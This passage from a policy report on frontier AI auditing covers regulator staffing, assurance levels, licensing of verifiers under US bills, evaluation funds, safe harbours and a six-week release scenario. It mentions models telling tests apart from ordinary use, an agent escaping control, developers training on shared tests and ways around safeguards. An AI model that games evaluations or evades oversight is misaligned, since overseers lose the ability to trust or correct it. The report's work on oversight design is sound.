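| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
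| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Telecommunications devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that if frontier AI turns out to be as critical as nuclear power or aviation, a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of public auditors. In aviation and medical devices, 70% to 90% of the public staff are technical specialists. The share at AISI was about 36% in August 2025, although AISI also makes grants and advises ministers.

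The method is crude, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. The highest estimate comes from multiplying 40 people by between 31 and 50, so a small error in the size of the nuclear cybersecurity industry would change the estimate by hundreds of people. Revenue is also a poor measure of the work involved. If AI companies' revenue quadrupled, so would the estimated number of auditors needed, even if the companies released no more models.

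The amount of testing may be a better basis for an estimate. Covering every frontier release would take 240 assessments a year, which would require about 65 people if three specialists worked on each. Stein and colleagues think some evaluations could need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat, and putting 12 people on every assessment would raise the total to about 260. Neither figure includes the lawyers, managers and security staff that a regulator also needs.

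European estimates fall within this range. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 people in the Office's safety and compliance units alone. Christoph and Transformer do not give the calculations behind these numbers.

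The safety unit has about 40 people, roughly a quarter of Pour Demain's figure and fewer than the 65 needed for the lightest version of the testing programme. AISI's technical staff could carry out that version if they did nothing else. The EU, the UK and the US may not each need the full number, because it would be wasteful for all three to repeat every test. But sharing the work requires each government to trust results it did not produce, and developers to accept that governments will share their findings with each other.

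### The case for relying on private testers

Some of this evidence suggests that governments should leave most testing to private organisations, which can pay more, hire foreigners, fill a post in weeks and keep publishing when a government changes its policy. In six months, METR raised commitments equal to roughly seven years of CAISSI's budget, and in 2026 it published detailed findings on several companies while CAISSI went quiet.

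The figures in the table also support this view. In accounting and telecommunications, where private firms do most of the auditing, the government needs fewer than 30 people even after the adjustment for size. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar approach for parts of AI, in which a private market under public supervision would handle audits of company governance and security, along with standard question sets that require only ordinary access to a model. The methods for these are relatively mature, and most don't expose information that would be dangerous if it leaked.

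They would not extend this to tests that involve a model's internals or its possible use in weapons. They think a company should choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. Accounting meets those conditions far better than frontier AI does. Some tests also require classified knowledge that a government would be reluctant to share with a private firm.

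Private testers such as METR need the developer's consent, just as AISI does. Only a law can give a public or private tester access that the developer would prefer to refuse.

A government that relies on private testers must also be able to recognise bad work, such as an evaluator giving a model too little computing power or missing signs that the model could distinguish the test from ordinary use. People learn to spot such mistakes mainly by running tests themselves. Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information, then wrote standard guidelines and gradually handed more of the auditing to private firms. Their study describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the auditing works, so it cannot show that this order is necessary. The pattern is still a reason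 for governments to keep running some of the hardest tests themselves, at least until there are standards for judging private auditors.

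## Proposals for building the capacity

An outside evaluation needs access, money, skilled people, a secure place to work and somebody with the authority to act on the result. Most proposals supply only one or two of these.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much a reader can rely on them. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks' work on one system to permanent monitoring of a whole company.

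| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, raw reasoning, next-word probabilities, filters on or off, a few internal documents | Standard tests did or did not find a dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
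| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access for several months, samples of training and test logs, computing records, the company's safety arguments, interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to every model and continuous monitoring for years, with authority to examine anything | There was no undisclosed major training run | Sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
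| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it gives better evidence than a company's own assessment. It is also fairly cheap. Auditing 20 releases a year would cost $6 million to $12 million.

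An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. This is riskier at the leading companies, where a mistaken conclusion could do more damage, so Brundage and colleagues want those companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They suggest that a company could count as leading if it produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the best. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. These checks would make it harder for a company to hide that it had published only its most flattering results or changed the model after the audit.

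Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI come close to AAL-2 in length and in access to code and data, but OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview.

A sceptic could object that the levels measure effort instead of accuracy. Nobody knows what share of serious flaws an AAL-2 audit finds, so the higher level may inspire more confidence than the audit deserves. Auditors could find out by adopting a practice from forensic laboratories that Kalkar and colleagues recommend, in which a certifying body secretly includes cases with known answers in an evaluator's ordinary work and checks whether the evaluator gets them right.

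The levels also give no one a right of access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors can. That would discourage companies that have agreed to an audit from withholding things, but a company can still decline to be audited.

### What the top two levels lack

An AAL-3 auditor has to know that no important model is missing from the audit, which requires an account of how the company used all its computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together, they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If the records left a tenth of that unexplained, the company could have used it to train an undisclosed model above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*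 (2026), a bill introduced in July.

A company could falsify ordinary records, so auditors would need cryptographic evidence that a particular training run produced a particular model. They would also need software that detects when a deployed model's behaviour drifts and automatically withdraws the auditors' earlier conclusion.

At AAL-4, auditors can't even assume that the hardware works as claimed. The chips would have to provide proof of which software they were running, and auditors would take some of them apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this level to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

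Secure computing environments are further along but still at an early stage. Anthropic and AISI have tried one that uses protected Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended early trials at the leading companies because otherwise the methods may not be ready when a government needs them.

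### Licensing private verifiers

The levels describe what a good audit involves, but a company can still hire a bad auditor. Under a licensing scheme, a government decides which private bodies are competent and independent enough to act as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and can withdraw the licence. The table compares the main American measures. Its state rows follow an October 2026 summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

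| Measure | Who must undergo assessment | How often | By whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Nobody | No requirement | IVOs that the state designates | IVOs need the designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | Nobody | No requirement | Auditors on a state register | Auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | Nobody, since the pilot is voluntary | No requirement | Up to five IVOs that the state selects | Law passed in May 2026 |
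| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Every year | Competent auditors who are financially independent of frontier companies | 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Every year | A third party with no financial interest in the company | One year after enactment |
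| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | At least every six months | An IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce | One year after the first suitable IVO gets its licence |

Approved verifiers will be available in California, but companies won't have to use them. Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence if they are sued. Of these state laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits.

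Licensing evaluators also requires a standard to judge them by. Kalkar and colleagues point out that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. A state might therefore license organisations that keep good records but miss dangerous abilities, and the licence would make their wrong findings more persuasive.

Kalkar and colleagues propose starting with what an official can check now, such as technical expertise, conflicts of interest and record-keeping, and adding requirements as the methods improve. They would also license each IVO only for particular kinds of work, so an IVO that is good at assessing classroom tutors would have no authority to assess hacking. This is a reasonable way to begin, but for the first few years a licence would be better evidence of an IVO's honesty than of its skill at finding dangers.

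### Checking the plan or the model

One of the FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check is a yearly audit, in which an outsider would decide whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own published safety plan. The developer would write the plan, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for it.

A company could pass this audit with a poor plan. Suppose the plan calls for hacking tests with 2.5 million tokens per task. The company runs them as promised, finds nothing alarming and gets a clean audit, even though it never tested with 50 million tokens, which would let the best models complete much longer tasks.

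The licensed IVO has a broader job. It judges whether a very large developer's plan, management, monitoring and protections are adequate, including for models that the developer uses only internally. It could object to the token limit. However, the bill does not require it to test each new model before release. An applicant for a licence must describe the tests and methods it would use, so the amount of testing would depend on what the Commerce Department accepted.

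The IVO would also have to apply a difficult standard, under which a developer's protections are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Evaluators can measure how often a model completes a simulated attack, but they have no comparable way to measure the probability of a real disaster, let alone weigh it against the benefits. Kalkar and colleagues also object that such laws would produce a profession that studies catastrophes and neglects the more common harms that arise when, for example, a bank or hospital uses a model.

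If an emergent capability shows that an earlier finding no longer holds, the bill gives the IVO seven days to send a new report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to suppress an unfavorable report. The developer could still choose a more lenient IVO the next time, because the bill lets developers hire and pay their own.

A very large developer spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so two $1 million assessments would add only about 0.06%. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* nevertheless reported industry complaints about "aggressive" auditing in the draft that preceded the bill. Companies have a stronger case against giving outsiders sensitive data than against the fee.

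The leading developers have accepted the general idea of independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside reviews. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a rival draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's version pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

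### The FRONTIER Act after the elections

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and the House referred it to two committees in July. If Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The original bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, released an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stronger rules. The full text of the revision was not yet public at the end of the month.

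The case for one national rule is that companies cannot easily follow 50 different ones. But a national rule can lock in a weak standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who opposes a three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The bill's own timetable strengthens Fiefia's point. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of August. If the first suitable IVO then got its licence in March 2028, the very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until that September. Compulsory audits in Illinois are due to begin earlier, in 2028.

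The 2026 elections improved the chances of a federal AI law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but it is unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects the president's veto to be the main obstacle. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members to override a veto.

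Passing the bill would not by itself create a capable regulator, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives first mentions the official who would license the IVOs in its list of definitions, and the registration fees that developers pay would cover only the cost of registering them. Hiring staff who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one would require other funding.

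### Public institutes that can insist on access

The government could also do the testing itself and require developers to cooperate. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one version, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025. Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them.

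Under Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check compliance before a release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers would have to give all of them the access they need. Cantwell may chair the Senate's commerce committee again now that Democrats have won the chamber.

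These proposals address a weakness of voluntary access, which is that a developer that expects bad findings can refuse to be audited. Many campaigners also want audits to be compulsory. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for government-set standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

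Evaluators need staff as well as legal powers. The 65 to 260 people needed to cover every release would cost $13 million to $52 million a year, more than CAISSI's whole budget. Wiblin suggests adding money for CAISSI to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. This may be the quickest federal option because Congress would not first have to agree on a new system of regulation.

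The most serious objection is that a government able to hold up a release might do so to punish a company it dislikes, or might approve a dangerous model from a company it favours. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whatever the reasons, developers have seen that the administration is willing to intervene.

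Written reasons and outside review would limit the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give the factual basis for the suspension and the conditions for ending it. The secretary could still act without the agreement of the department's AI security official. Anthropic's draft would instead require the department to persuade a federal judge, which protects companies better but takes longer in an emergency. A public tester that publishes its methods and results would help under either system, because outsiders could see when the decision-maker ignored the evidence.

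### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their investments. If one agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could try another. Kalkar and colleagues use this history to argue that AI companies should pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator.

In their design, the law would require companies to pay into a fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay a licensed IVO for each job. Neither the companies nor the IVOs could help run the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block that work. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is the best evidence that this could work.

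*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary version that could start sooner. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Four companies giving $10 million each would raise $40 million, more than twice the $18 million that a year of testing would cost with cheap benchmarks. With the most expensive benchmarks, a year would cost about $104 million, or $26 million per company.

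Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge because a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending. The FRONTIER Act's measure of AI development spending would be fairer because it counts spending regardless of how a company records it.

A voluntary fund also lasts only as long as its donors want it to. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to finance the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board still needs the company to keep adding more. AI companies could let a fund run down after a year of embarrassing reports, so a compulsory fund is more credible.

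Developers can object that a fund might send evaluators who do not understand their systems, and that every new team has to learn those systems from scratch. Spending a week on this matters when a test lasts only four weeks. Koivula and Tlaie would let an evaluator stay with a company for a set period before another takes over. The administrator could also hear security objections, provided the developer had to give reasons and could not choose the replacement.

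With the fund, evaluators would no longer fear losing a fee, but they would still need enough access to the model. An evaluator with a guaranteed salary but only four days with the model would still produce a superficial report.

### Protecting researchers who have no contract

Licences and funds are for organisations. A graduate student who finds a way around a model's safeguards has only an ordinary account, which the company can close, and may worry about being sued for breaking the terms of use.

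Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which legally protect people who test models in good faith and follow established practices. Such a law might stop a company from suing or banning a researcher who reported a flaw privately, took no customer data and gave the company time to fix it. It would cost the public little and could add many more people to the search for unexpected abilities and interactions.

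The obvious risk is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Conditions can deal with much of this, because anyone who sells a jailbreak or uses it against a stranger has broken them. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a gap in liability, so a researcher who caused real damage should still be responsible for it. Honest accidents would be harder to handle. In July, AISI's own tests reached real people on the internet, even though AISI has security staff, which a student does not.

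Under a safe harbour, researchers could find flaws in released products, often after customers had begun using them. They still wouldn't get a helpful-only model or see what happens inside a company.

The FRONTIER Act instead protects licensed IVOs. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO that had assessed it only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Such broad protection is understandable, since no small nonprofit could afford to be liable for a billion-dollar disaster, but it would also cover careless IVOs. The threat of losing their licence would have to deter carelessness, as the threat of lawsuits does in financial auditing.

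### Shared buildings and shared tests

Small evaluators could also share the expensive parts of their work. If ten organisations that each do four assessments a year shared one $2 million secure facility, security would cost them $50,000 per assessment instead of $500,000.

The United States may be able to use existing institutions to evaluate frontier AI models instead of building a new one. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors for the government's classified hacking tests. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal officials would still make the final decision.

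Adding an assessor takes more time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because much of the equipment already exists. However, the proposal deals mainly with hacking, and a government centre, like a ministry, can't publish classified findings, so the public would know only that a second group of experts had done an assessment.

Shared test suites would save money in the same way. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for methods that every evaluator could use on equal terms. However, a developer that obtained a shared suite could train on it and spoil every evaluator's results at once. Evaluators could reduce this risk by sharing the software and most of the questions while each keeps some questions private. They could also share facilities but give each team separate machines and internet controls, so that one mistake would not expose every developer's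 models, as the errors at Irregular did.

Sharing a facility does not help much if everyone needs it in the same week. Developers often release models around the same time, so a shared facility would need spare capacity that sits idle for part of the year.

### Dividing the work between countries

Governments could save still more by not repeating each other's tests. If the American, British and European bodies each took a third of the assessments in a basic programme, each would need about 22 people instead of 65, plus a few to repeat a sample of the others' work.

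The international network of government institutes has already run joint tests, and Cantwell's framework calls for common safety standards and shared information among allies. Neither commits a country to accept another's results. Under such an agreement, Britain would have to rely on CAISSI, which has stopped publishing, and the EU might have to defend a fine in court using a test that British officials had run. Developers might also share less with AISI if they knew the report would go to a regulator in Brussels.

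A modest version avoids most of these problems. The institutes could agree on what a report must contain, exchange methods and warn each other about serious findings, but still make their own decisions. This would save less staff time, but a country that could not get early access would at least learn what to look for.

Cantwell also proposes a secure channel to China for AI emergencies. The channel could carry a warning about an agent that had escaped control, but it would not let either country check the other's models. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might be necessary for such checks.

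### One release in six weeks

Suppose a developer announces it will release a new model in six weeks, or 30 working days. The model can work for days with email and web access, and the company's staff have been using it for two months. The table shows what auditors could establish before the release under three of the proposals. In the second column, a licensed IVO has already been working with the company for a year under the FRONTIER Act. In the third, a public institute can compel access and has a secure facility ready.

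| Question | AAL-1 audit | Licensed IVO | Public institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model carry out serious attacks with its filters off? | Yes, if existing tests are hard enough | Only if its approved methods include such tests | Yes, with help from specialists who know classified information |
| How well do the safeguards resist attack? | Basic failures only | From the company's evidence | Yes, in hours of expert effort |
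| Did the company follow its own release rules? | On paper | Yes | Only if it also asks for the records |
| Does the company monitor the model properly in internal use? | No | Yes | Only if its powers cover internal use |
| Do many copies behave worse together? | No | Probably not | Perhaps, if it has already built the test |
| How much would the model help a novice in a laboratory? | No | No | No |

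The AAL-1 auditor might spend the first week arranging access, the next four testing, and the last writing the report. If the auditor finds a danger in the fifth week, the company has little time to fix it, and the auditor has no time to check the fix.

The IVO knows the company, but its legal deadlines are tight for a six-week release. Suppose it decides on day 21 that a new hacking ability has made its last report out of date. It must send a new report by day 28. The company has until day 35 to say what it will do, and the IVO has until day 42, the day of the release, to judge whether that is enough. The timetable does not require the company to delay the release. Only an emergency order could stop it, and only if the danger were both imminent and catastrophic.

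The public institute could learn the most about the model itself if the company did not contest the demand for access. A court dispute could easily last longer than the six weeks available. The institute also could not run a new laboratory trial in that time, because the practical work would take eight weeks.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly different findings go out of date. Results about a model go out of date fastest, because new prompts and attacks keep appearing, while findings about who makes decisions in a company can hold for much longer. The IVO should therefore finish reviewing the company's rules and monitoring before a release date is set, and leave the six weeks for testing the model. It could have started reviewing the monitoring two months earlier, when the company's staff began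 using the model.
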